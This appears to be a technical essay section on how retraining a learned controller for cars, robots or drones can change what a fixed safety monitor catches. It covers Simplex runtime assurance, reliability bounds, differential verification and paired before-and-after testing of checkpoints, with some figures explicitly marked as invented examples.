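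Testing a predictor on a new task is different from testing it on a new checkpoint, though. Huang and colleagues also report that ActProbe works on controllers it did not learn from. They used it while fine-tuning a robot's controller with PPO, and the robot reached the usual level of performance with 2.9 times fewer interactions. The alarms were evidently useful during that training, but we can't tell from the faster learning whether ActProbe caught the same share of failures at the end as at the beginning. Retraining could also make a robot's movements smoother without making them correct, and its failures would then come with less warning.

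As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare a frozen predictor of this kind on the same robot controller before and after retraining. The experiment with the cube-placing robot comes close, but its judge used images of the scene, so it mainly tested the effect of changes in how the robot failed.

### People who have learned when an AI errs

People often serve as the checker too. A driver who supervises a driver-assistance system learns where it makes mistakes and pays more attention there. If an update changes where the system makes mistakes, the driver may be alert in the wrong places.

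In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this with an online game. Paid players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

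Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average. The correct answers were random, so players couldn't learn to do the task themselves. They could make money only by learning when Marvin erred, for instance on blue squares. A player who learned this perfectly would compute the answers for blue squares, accept Marvin's advice on everything else and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. A longer paper on the project, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that players learned the pattern in Marvin's errors more easily if it involved fewer features and if Marvin erred every time the pattern applied.

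After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of players, its errors were still on the same kind of object. A second group got a compatible update, which added no new errors. For example, Marvin might now err only on small blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, which made Marvin err on some objects that it used to get right.

Players with the incompatible update did worse than players whose Marvin had never improved. The compatible update raised scores.

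In the worst case, all of Marvin's new errors fall outside the blue squares, and the player carries on as before. Out of 100 objects, the player computes 20 and accepts 80, of which 15 are now wrong. The player earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, down from 320 cents before the update. The update reduces Marvin's mistakes by a quarter, but the player's coverage falls from 100% to zero.

The real players noticed the change and adapted, so scores settled again. An emergency brake can't notice a change or adapt to it. Relearning can be harmful, however, because the players discovered the new weak spot by losing money on it, and a driver might discover one by crashing.

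The game isolates the effect of a change in Marvin's errors, because players could see the same features of each object before and after the update. The researchers chose where Marvin would err, so the game shows how people respond to an incompatible update but not how often retraining produces one.

Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. They trained one version of each on 200 examples and another on 5,000, then calculated a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also got right. The new version had a higher AUC in all six comparisons, but the compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Going from 200 to 5,000 examples is a bigger step than most routine updates, so these scores probably overstate the problem. The lowest score may also reflect a new version that ranked patients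 better but gave fewer correct answers, since AUC measures only the ranking.

Bansal and colleagues call an update "locally compatible" if the new version is right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it. Such an update may add errors where the user would check anyway. If the user's habits stay the same, this condition is equivalent to the weaker of the two derived earlier from Popov and Strigini's work, under which an update may add covered failures but no uncovered ones.

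To make updates more compatible, the team changed the quantity that training minimizes:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on examples the old version got right)

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In tests on the same three prediction tasks, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss in performance, but further gains required much larger losses. The penalty applies to every new error, including those that a user would catch.

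*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) tailored the penalty to individual users instead, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. It builds on the idea of compatibility but doesn't repeat the game, and no direct replication of the game appears to have been published.

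## Proofs that hold for any controller, and proofs repeated after retraining

The coverage of every checker described so far depends on the controller. Engineers can avoid this dependence by using a runtime assurance monitor whose guarantee holds for any controller. The proof of this guarantee takes only a few lines, but its assumptions are hard to satisfy in a real machine.

### The Simplex rule

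The best-known design of this kind is Simplex. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains how it works when the controller is a neural network. The machine has the learned controller, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that selects which of the two controls the machine. The backup and the switch together act as the safety monitor.

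The switch relies on the recoverable set, R. A state belongs to R if the backup could take over there and keep the machine safe from then on. More exactly, no state in R is unsafe, and if the backup acts from a state in R, the next state is also in R.

A state can be safe without being recoverable. Phan and colleagues' simulations include an artificial pancreas, which pumps insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin makes blood sugar dangerously low, and the pump can't take insulin back out, so the backup can only stop pumping. A patient whose blood sugar is still normal may already have received too much insulin for the backup to prevent a dangerous low.

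At every time step, the monitor applies the same rule:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The switch predicts the machine's state one time step later if the machine carries out that action.
3. If the predicted state is in R, the machine carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, the backup acts instead.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, prove by induction that this rule keeps the machine safe. Suppose the machine starts in R. If the learned controller acts, the switch has just checked that the next state is in R. If the backup acts, the next state is in R by definition of R. The machine therefore never leaves R, which contains no unsafe states.

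The proof does not depend on the learned controller, which could be excellent, untrained or designed to be unsafe, so it is still valid after retraining. The monitor's coverage is 100% with any controller. A bad update can still make the machine less useful, because the backup will take over more often.

### Stopping for a truck and for a hidden pedestrian

The emergency brake from the earlier examples slows the car by 7 meters per second every second and takes 0.2 seconds to react. From a speed of v meters per second, the car needs this distance to stop:

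d(v) = 0.2v + v²/14

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 meters per second, this is 2.8 + 13.8 = 16.6 meters. The state is recoverable if the gap ahead is at least that long.

Suppose the switch checks every tenth of a second, during which the car travels 1.4 meters. A truck is stopped in the lane, and the controller keeps proposing to drive on at 50 km/h. When the truck is 19 meters away, the gap at the next check will be 17.6 meters, so the switch allows the action. At 17.6 meters, the next gap would be 16.2 meters, which is too short, so the backup brakes. The car stops 1 meter from the truck.

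A monitor that simulated the controller one second ahead would let the car continue at 50 km/h until the truck was 13.9 meters away, and the car would then hit it. Looking two seconds ahead would work on this road but not on ice, where the car might need 100 meters to stop. Miller and colleagues use a machine with only three states to show that no fixed lookahead guarantees safety, because a crash can become unavoidable long before it happens. In some of their simulations of vehicles and aircraft following a leader, monitors with this kind of lookahead allowed safety violations.

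The emergency brake reacts only once its laser detects a pedestrian, but a recoverable set can account for people who might be hidden behind a parked van. If someone could step out 8 meters ahead, the car can stop in time only at 33 km/h or less, so the switch would not let the controller pass the van at 50 km/h. If engineers assume 3 meters instead, the limit is 19 km/h. The guarantee therefore slows the car on every street with parked vans, even when nobody is behind them.

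Phan and colleagues used the same kind of calculation for a small simulated rover that has a top speed of 0.8 meters per second and needs 20 cm to brake from that speed. They added a 20 cm margin and another 1 cm for obstacles that might protrude into the gaps between the rover's 32 distance sensors. At full speed, the backup takes over if the next reading would be below 41 cm. The learned controller regains control once the nearest obstacle is at least 81 cm away, which keeps control from constantly switching back and forth.

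### Checking one state at a time

Computing the whole recoverable set in advance can be infeasible for a machine with many state variables, especially if they include the positions of nearby obstacles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids this by checking only the state the machine is about to enter. The monitor simulates the learned controller for one step and then the backup for up to N steps. If the simulated backup safely reaches a state where it can keep the machine safe indefinitely, such as a standstill, the machine carries out the learned controller's action. Otherwise, the backup takes over. If the calculation takes too long, the monitor can treat the state as unrecoverable without losing the safety guarantee.

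This proof makes no assumptions about the learned controller either. Part of the backup can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the monitor simulates the backup before relying on it. Bastani proposes training this network on states that the learned controller reaches. A retrained controller may reach other states, where the backup is less effective. The monitor would then intervene more often, but the machine would still be safe.

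Developers may want a monitor that intervenes less. Miller and colleagues point out that the Simplex rule can forbid actions that would have been safe, because it doesn't account for what the learned controller would do next. In one of their examples, the rule keeps the machine out of a state where the backup would fail, even though the untrusted controller would leave that state safely.

They therefore trained the switch by reinforcement learning, with a large penalty for unsafe states. It usually let the untrusted controller act more of the time than lookahead monitors did, often by more than 50%, and it had no safety violations in their tests. The tests varied the starting positions and speeds but not the controller. In the example above, a switch that had learned to trust the controller in the dangerous state would be wrong if retraining changed what the controller did there. So making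 a monitor less intrusive can make its coverage depend on the controller again.

### What happens when an assumption fails

The guarantee needs all of the following to be true:

- The monitor's model correctly predicts how the machine will move.
- The monitor knows the full state of the machine and its surroundings. Phan and colleagues assume this and note that reconstructing missing information from past observations is "error-prone".
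- The backup works in every state that the monitor treats as recoverable.
- The machine starts in a recoverable state, and the switch always acts in time.

Suppose the road is wet, so the car slows by only 5 meters per second every second. It now needs 22 meters to stop from 50 km/h, but the monitor still calculates 16.6. The backup starts to brake 17.6 meters from the truck, as before, and the car hits it at 24 km/h.

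How often this happens depends on the controller. One that begins to brake gently 40 meters from the truck never needs the backup, so the monitor's error does no harm. Retraining might teach the controller to brake later, for example because the reward favors quick progress. The backup would then have to stop the car, and on a wet road it would fail. Because its model is wrong, the monitor treats some unrecoverable states as recoverable, and retraining can change how often the car enters them.

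The earlier experiment with a simulated vehicle that became heavier shows that a wrong model can cause collisions in practice.

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tested how much error their monitor could tolerate. They built a Simplex system for a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor rotates an arm to keep a rod balanced upright at its end. The monitor calculates an instability index from the angles and speeds of the rod and the arm. The rule for switching controllers does not depend on the neural controller. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control when the index falls below 0.1.

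The team sampled states at the edge of the supposedly recoverable set and simulated the backup from them, with the model's parameters changed by 5%. They found no state from which the backup failed, though they note that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

They also left out the one-step prediction, partly because the system has very little time for calculations. Their monitor therefore reacts only after the pendulum has left the estimated set. This never caused a problem in their experiments, probably because the estimated set is much smaller than the true one. But in principle, one bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery, and retraining can change how bad the controller's worst command is.

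The neural controller's commands took up to 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, nearly all of the 4-millisecond control cycle. The monitor checks for late commands, so the backup can take over if the network is too slow.

Neither experiment retrained a controller while the monitor had a wrong model, so they don't show how much coverage would change. Cars also face moving obstacles, which the rover did not. Even a stationary car isn't safe if another driver can run into it, so a recoverable set for traffic has to assume limits on what other people will do.

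### A monitor that is probably perfect

Engineers may have a proof and still doubt that its assumptions hold. Littlewood and Rushby developed a way to reason about such doubts after one of them helped assess Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two shutdown systems. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands. The other was hard-wired and so simple that it could plausibly have no design faults.

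They call a component "perfect" if it will never fail, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that the controller fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the monitor is not perfect. Then:

P(accident) ≤ p_A × p_B

An accident requires both a controller failure and an imperfect monitor. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect monitor catches nothing. They can then multiply the two probabilities because the monitor's imperfection does not vary between demands. Learning that the monitor has a fault somewhere does not change the probability that the controller will fail on a given demand.

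Two failure rates can't be multiplied in this way because both components may tend to fail on the same demands. The covariance term measures this tendency.

In the worked example, the controller fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, so the product is one in 100,000. An allowance for mistakes that could affect both components, such as a misunderstanding of the safety requirements, adds another one in 100,000, bringing the total to about two in 100,000.

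Retraining can't invalidate the product by lowering coverage, because the calculation already assumes that an imperfect monitor has no coverage. Developers still have to measure the new controller's failure rate. The method also can't show any benefit from a monitor with known gaps. An emergency brake that can't detect cyclists coming from the side is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is the controller's own failure rate.

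The bound also averages over two possibilities. In the example, there is a 99% chance that the monitor prevents every accident and a 1% chance that it may prevent none. If the monitor is imperfect, every car with the same design has the same fault, and retraining can make the controller trigger it more often.

Accidents that the monitor causes need a separate term. Littlewood and Rushby give this bound on the total risk per unit of time:

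risk ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B × P₂)

The left half covers missed failures. c₁ is the loss from each one, F_A is the controller's failure rate, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures. M₁ is the rate of failures from anything the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor. The right half covers unnecessary interventions, and c₂ is the loss from each one. P₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at avoiding them, F_B is the rate at which an imperfect monitor would intervene unnecessarily, and M₂ is the rate of unnecessary interventions from shared parts.

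The controller's failure rate appears only in the left half, so a better controller doesn't reduce the risk from unnecessary interventions. Littlewood and Rushby consider a P₁ of one in 1,000 enough for a large reduction in missed failures. For P₂, engineers may need one in a million, unless false alarms do little harm or tests show they would be rare.

American Airlines Flight 903 shows how a monitor's false alarm can cause harm. In 1997, the plane stalled several times and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. One of its monitors was specified to treat roll rates that high as errors from a faulty data connection, so it reset the connection. The pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

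A perfect monitor can therefore still intervene at the wrong time if it checks for the wrong sign. Littlewood and Rushby argue that engineers should measure how reliable the sign is, since this varies by situation.

Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A separate computer could detect low fuel, but the warning system used its warnings only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

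### Retraining behind a proven monitor

If the monitor's guarantee holds for any controller, developers can retrain the controller while the machine is running. Phan and colleagues do this in their Neural Simplex design. While the backup controller is running the machine, the learned controller keeps proposing actions, but the machine doesn't carry them out. A simulation calculates what each action would have done, and training penalizes the unrecoverable ones.

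They ran the rover from 10,000 random starting positions. The backup took over in 456 of these runs, which led to about 71,000 training updates. They then tested several checkpoints without the backup, always from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Outcome of the run | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
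| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

These updates helped more than 3 million additional samples of ordinary training did. The totals don't show whether the last 8 failures were among the original 100 or regressions. With a sound monitor, this doesn't affect safety, because the backup would have prevented an accident in either case.

The artificial pancreas controller improved even faster. Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped its initial training early, and it then chose an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it no longer did so in any test run.

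The penalty was necessary in a separate test with a pendulum. Controllers trained only on the backup's corrected actions chose an unrecoverable action in every test run, while controllers penalized for their own bad proposals never did. Recording the monitor's action had also often worked poorly in the docking experiments.

### Proving the controller safe again

Some machines have no backup controller that engineers can trust in every recoverable state. For these machines, developers can try to prove that the learned controller itself is safe, but they have to repeat the proof whenever the weights change. This proof also gets harder as the network grows, whereas the Simplex proof is the same for a network of any size.

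In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) combine the proof with the retraining. They simulated a rectangular robot that had to move between two rooms without touching the walls. Their method divides the robot's possible positions and orientations into small boxes. For each box, it calculates the range of commands the network could give anywhere inside it, then uses that range to calculate a region covering every place the robot might be one step later. Any part of that region outside the boxes known to be safe counts as possibly unsafe.

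Retraining penalizes the volume that may be unsafe, which the method recalculates in every training round, or epoch. The table shows the change after 50 epochs. The ordinary training loss measures how poorly the controller imitates the example trajectories.

| Hidden layers | Minimum box width | Boxes | Possibly unsafe volume | Ordinary training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 50 neurons | 0.1 m | 6,990 | −84.6% | +7% |
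| 3 layers of 50 neurons | 0.25 m | 1,180 | −54.4% | +6% |
| 2 layers of 50 neurons | 0.1 m | 5,536 | −30.9% | +7% |

The volume is an upper limit, so it includes states from which the robot would be safe. Some of the reduction may come from more precise calculations rather than better driving. A busy doorway and a corner that the robot never visits also count equally toward the volume.

The total can also shrink even if the new checkpoint does worse in some boxes. But the method also lists the boxes, so developers could look for ones that the old checkpoint handled safely and the new one might not. If the system has a monitor, they could then focus on the boxes where it would not help. Vlantis and colleagues didn't test this.

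Scaling up would be difficult because the number of boxes grows rapidly with each additional state variable. The robot's state has only three variables, and the larger networks have about 5,500 adjustable numbers.

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) presents a method that doesn't need a model of the machine. It uses a certificate, a function that gives every state a number. The number must be zero or higher in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and it must change in a way that keeps it from falling below zero while the machine runs. If all three conditions hold everywhere, the machine is safe. A second neural network can learn the certificate alongside the controller.

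The team simulated a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others and recorded the states that violated the certificate's conditions. They then retrained both networks on those states. For comparison, they retrained another copy only on the unsafe states the drone had reached.

| Share of time | Before retraining | Retrained on unsafe states | Retrained on certificate violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone is in a safe state | 93.99% | 96.61% | 99.13% |
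| Certificate is not negative | 87.03% | – | 100% |
| Certificate changes as required | 45.38% | – | 90.66% |

Certificate violations can reveal dangerous behavior before the drone gets too close to another, which may explain why they were more useful for training. But a certificate that violates one of its conditions 9% of the time doesn't prove that the controller is safe. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that retraining will improve the controller, although they never saw it make the controller worse.

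In another test, researchers left a ship's controller unchanged and retrained only its certificate, which then had far fewer violations. After retraining a controller, developers could also retrain its outdated certificate to fit the new controller better. But if a safety monitor used the certificate to decide when to intervene, this would change the monitor too, and developers would need to measure its coverage again.

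### Proving how much has changed

Developers can also compare the old and new networks directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that tries to prove that two networks' outputs differ by less than a chosen amount, ε, for every input in a given region. The paper's main application is pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller and is often followed by retraining.

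Analyzing the networks separately gives a loose bound on how much their outputs differ. Suppose the old network multiplies its input by 1 and the new one multiplies it by 1.01, and the input lies between −1 and 1. The old output lies between −1 and 1 and the new one between −1.01 and 1.01. From these ranges alone, the outputs could differ by up to 2.01. The actual difference is 0.01 times the input, so it never exceeds 0.01. VeryDiff goes through both networks layer by layer and tracks the difference between them as well as their separate ranges.

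This made VeryDiff more than 10 times as fast as other tools in eight of nine comparisons, and 4.5 times as fast in the ninth, by median time. On pruned networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, its median speedup over a leading general-purpose tool was more than 300-fold. In the worst case, every known method still takes computing time that grows exponentially with network size.

Teuber and colleagues show that tracking differences has a basic limitation: it doesn't help prove that both networks always choose the same option from a list. They propose a weaker requirement that accounts for the network's confidence, and VeryDiff could prove it in many more cases than the general-purpose tool.

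VeryDiff works on feed-forward networks with the same number of layers, a condition that two checkpoints of one controller normally meet. Because retraining is supposed to change the controller, developers could require near-identical behavior only where the monitor is weak, such as with cyclists coming from the side, and allow changes elsewhere. This would help prevent new failures that the monitor would miss.

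Even then, ε limits only the difference in a single decision. If the new controller drives slightly faster at each step, the differences can add up until the car is going too fast for the brake. The developers also have to describe the region mathematically. That is fairly easy if the controller's inputs are the positions and speeds of nearby road users, but nobody can easily write down the set of all camera images that show a cyclist coming from the side.

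## Tests that compare two checkpoints

Developers who can't prove that a new checkpoint is safe with the old monitor can run the old and new checkpoints through the same simulated situations and compare the results. Putting a cyclist into a simulator is much easier than describing every camera image of one, as a proof would require.

### Four runs per scenario

A scenario consists of a starting state and everything else the tester fixes, such as the weather, the route and the simulator's random seed. For each scenario:

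1. The old checkpoint drives without the monitor, and the tester records every command.
2. The simulator repeats the run with the monitor active.
3. The new checkpoint drives the same scenario without the monitor.
4. The simulator repeats that run with the monitor active.

In steps 2 and 4, the tester can use the driving study's replay method so that an early false alarm can't change the run.

A checkpoint's outcome is "safe" if it doesn't crash on its own, "covered failure" if it crashes only without the monitor, and "accident" if it crashes both times. With two checkpoints, there are nine possible combinations:

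| Old checkpoint | New: safe | New: covered failure | New: accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No change | Regression that the monitor catches | Regression that the monitor misses |
| Covered failure | Fix that prevents no accident | No change | Failure that the monitor no longer catches |
| Accident | Fix that prevents an accident | Failure that the monitor now catches | No change |

The top right cell contains the safe situations that retraining turned into accidents. The cell below it is just as bad for people on the road, because the old system also avoided those crashes.

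The tester needs to record false alarms separately because they can occur in any of the nine cells. During the replays, the tester can count alarms that have no effect on the car. To find accidents that the monitor causes, the tester has to run each checkpoint again with the brake active from the start.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs 2,400 scenarios and gets these invented results:

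| Old checkpoint | New: safe | New: covered failure | New: accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1,930 | 30 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Covered failure | 200 | 120 | 0 | 320 |
| Accident | 20 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 2,150 | 150 | 100 | 2,400 |

The controller's failures fell from 400 to 250, but the monitor's coverage fell from 80% to 60%, so accidents rose from 80 to 100. There were 40 regressions, but the net increase was only 20 because the new checkpoint also avoided 20 of the old accidents.

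McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain the increase. It ignores the 2,340 scenarios in which both systems had an accident or neither did. If retraining had made no difference to the overall accident rate, each of the other 60 would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The test calculates

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (40 − 20) / √60 = 2.58

where b is the number of scenarios that became accidents and c is the number that stopped being accidents. Changes between covered failures and accidents count too, though there are none in this example. Chance alone would produce a z this far from zero only about 1% of the time. If few scenarios changed, an exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly.

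If the two sets of runs were unrelated, comparing 80 accidents in 2,400 runs with 100 in 2,400 would give a z of only 1.52, which is weak evidence. Pairing the runs helps because it excludes the 60 accidents that both checkpoints had.

McNemar's test only assesses the net change. If 40 scenarios had become accidents and 40 had stopped being accidents, z would be zero, but there would still be 40 regressions to investigate.

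In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the same arithmetic to robot controllers, comparing two test conditions rather than two checkpoints. They ran 8,000 pairs of simulated tasks, adding a sudden change, such as a moved target, to one run in each pair. The success rate of a controller called MolmoAct2 fell from 80.3% without the change to 66.9% with it, a net loss of 1,072 tasks. It failed 1,336 tasks only with the change and 264 only without it.

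A weak controller can also appear robust because it has few successes to lose. SmolVLA had the smallest net loss of the 14 controllers, 11 percentage points, but it failed 56% of the tasks it could do without the change. Testers should therefore also report regressions as a share of the situations that the old checkpoint handled safely. In the worked example, this is 40 out of 2,000, or 2%.

### Putting both checkpoints in the same situation

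Two checkpoints that start the same trip soon meet different traffic, as happened in the driving study. The tester might then record a run as safe even though the new checkpoint never met the pedestrian that the old one did.

One remedy is to start the comparison just before the hazard. Zhang and colleagues recorded each robot's actions and repeated them exactly until the moment of the change, so both runs had the same history. A tester could likewise replay the old checkpoint's driving, then let each checkpoint take over a few seconds before the pedestrian appears.

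Some simulators can't save and reload their state. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a 2018 paper on testing aircraft collision-avoidance systems, instead returns its simulator to an earlier state by replaying the random seeds from the beginning. This works only if the simulator is deterministic once the seeds are fixed.

CARLA, the simulator in the driving study, isn't always deterministic. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) reran a test two more times if its result was sizable, then used the median of the three results. A tester can also compare the old checkpoint with itself. Any regressions that appear are false ones caused by noise, and they show how many false regressions to expect when comparing the old checkpoint with the new one.

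However, starting both checkpoints from the old one's approach can hide an important change. If the new checkpoint would pass parked vans faster, a test that hands over control at the old speed removes the extra speed that makes the brake fail. The tester should therefore also start both from the new checkpoint's approach and let both drive complete trips. Short tests show only whether the new checkpoint can handle a given situation, so complete trips are needed to show whether it gets into more dangerous ones.

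### Why rare accidents make retesting expensive

If each run has probability p of an accident, the probability of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a tester sees no accidents in n runs, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the "rule of three".

Even if none of the 2,400 scenarios had changed from safe to accident, the true rate of such regressions could still be as high as 1 in 800. At that rate, a fleet that met a million similar situations a day would have 1,250 regressions.

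To show that a car has fewer than one accident per million kilometers, developers need about 3 million km of driving without an accident. If they rely on this evidence alone, they have to start again after every retraining. Showing a low fatality rate takes even more driving because deaths are rarer. *Certified Control* (2021) says it would take 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles at the time and has since passed 200 million, but not all with the same version of its software.

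Simulation is faster. Yousefizadeh and colleagues needed about two minutes per test case, so 3 million cases would take 11 years on one simulator but four days on a thousand. Comparing two good checkpoints still takes many runs, because only scenarios where their outcomes differ count. In the worked example, the outcome changed in 1 scenario in 40. If changes were a thousand times rarer, the tester would need 2.4 million pairs of runs to get the same z.

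The runs also have to be independent. The driving study's 2,400 scenarios used only 150 routes. If all runs on the same route ended the same way, the 2,400 runs would provide no more information than 150, and the upper bound after a perfect result would be 2% instead of 0.125%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a conservative method that doesn't require independence.

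### How much of the old version's record still counts

Developers would save a lot of testing if the old version's record counted toward the new one. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, point out that this discards relevant evidence, since small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. However, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that reusing data from earlier versions of learned components is probably infeasible, because nobody can adequately explain how the models work.

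How much evidence can carry over from the old version depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. As described earlier, Littlewood and colleagues showed that even 5% doubt allows a very bad worst case before any testing. They also calculated how quickly testing improves that worst case. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse.

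| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

A few tests greatly improve the worst case, but no number of tests brings it below 0.1%, because it is always possible that the old system only just met its limit and the new one is no better. To claim a lower figure, the assessor needs stronger evidence about how good the old system was.

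Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to use the old system's estimated reliability as the starting estimate for the new one and then update it with new tests, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse.

More evidence of the old version's safety can increase the amount of new testing required. In an example from Salako and colleagues, an assessor wants 95% confidence that a car has at most one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Without evidence from an old version, the assessor needs 75.5 million fatality-free miles if they are already 90% confident that the developers met a much stricter target. The old version's fatality-free miles can reduce this requirement, but in several of their calculations the benefit peaked at around 500 million old miles, and with still more the new driving required eventually grew without limit. This happens because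 the assumptions allow a poor new version to follow an almost perfect old one, and a longer fatality-free record makes that combination look more likely.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that the amount of new driving needed depends heavily on the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. At 99% confidence, a suitable record from the old version can be enough without any new driving, but at 80% the new version still needs extensive driving of its own, even after the old one has driven 69 million miles without a fatality.

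A figure of 99% looks too high for a retrained controller with a fixed monitor. Terrosi and colleagues published rates that allow 40 comparisons between two checkpoints in the same traffic. In 34 of them (85%), the controller that failed less often on its own also had fewer accidents with the brake. This is only a rough guide, because the comparisons overlap and all come from one training run.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) quantifies how much new testing old evidence can replace when conditions change. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from winter could replace about 120 in summer, given 90% confidence that summer driving was no more dangerous. The car's software stayed the same, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. The ratio also depends on the paper's other assumptions, so developers can't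 simply apply it to a new checkpoint.

### Searching for failures that only the new version has

Randomly chosen scenarios are mostly easy, so developers can use a search algorithm to look for the difficult ones. The 2018 stress-testing paper describes a method for comparing two versions. It runs them in parallel simulators with the same random seeds, and a search algorithm looks for seeds that earn a high reward:

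- It gains a fixed reward if the new version fails and loses the same amount if the old one does.
- If neither fails, it earns more when the new version comes closer to failing and the old one stays further away.
- It also earns more for likely events than for bizarre ones.

For a car with a monitor, developers could treat each checkpoint and the monitor as one system. They would then search for accidents that happen only with the new checkpoint, and ignore failures that the monitor catches.

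*Adaptive Stress Testing* also reports a search for failures of a single system, a prototype that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters. In a separate test of almost 6 million simulated encounters, a later prototype had about 17 near collisions per 100,000 encounters. The search deliberately steered the aircraft toward near collisions, so the 18% is not an accident rate, and search results can't be used in McNemar's test or the rule of three.

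Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared InterFuser, a driving controller that uses cameras and lidar, with a version they had retrained on additional data, much as a developer would. Because there is no single correct way to drive, they judged both versions by rules such as "if a pedestrian appears ahead, the car should slow down". They varied the scenarios and the events added to them to find cases where one version broke a rule much more severely than the other.

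In one case, the search placed a pedestrian on a crosswalk and changed the weather to rain. The original controller stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained one kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian.

With the same number of simulations (500), this search found differences that were on average 40% larger than those found by random testing. At moderate settings, it also found nearly twice as many distinct cases. The team then used another algorithm to produce at most 30 rules per run summarizing the conditions in which the versions differed. Developers could check which of these conditions fall in the monitor's blind spots. The experiment had no monitor, and some of the differences favored the retrained version.

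A search can also drift toward situations that real cars will rarely encounter. The team started from recorded driving and penalized unfamiliar scenarios, which made the tests 47% closer to the recorded situations by the team's measure.

A controller may also fail in a situation where no controller could have succeeded, such as when a pedestrian steps out one meter ahead. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues identify avoidable failures through "state relaxation", which means creating an easier version of a situation, such as the same road with one obstacle removed. Anything that works in the harder situation should also work in the easier one, so a controller that does better in the harder one must have made an avoidable mistake in the easier one. When comparing two checkpoints, this method is most useful where both crash, because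 a safe run by the old checkpoint already shows that the new checkpoint's crash was avoidable.

Eniser and colleagues repeated these tests throughout training to catch mistakes that new updates introduced. They also started some training attempts from the situations where they had found mistakes. Across six simulated tasks, this clearly reduced mistakes in two, slightly reduced them in two and had mixed results in two. A mistake meant that the controller earned less reward than it could have, which did not always involve a crash.

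Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, found dangerous situations without using the controller. Their algorithm looked for a way through a level of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* and backed up whenever Mario died. The places where it had to back up were dangerous but survivable, so the team tested the controller from there. They then retrained it on examples of safe play nearby and tested it again. The retraining fixed most of the unsafe behavior they had found, while further ordinary training did not make the controller safer. Because these situations don't depend on any particular controller, developers could use the same collection to test every checkpoint.

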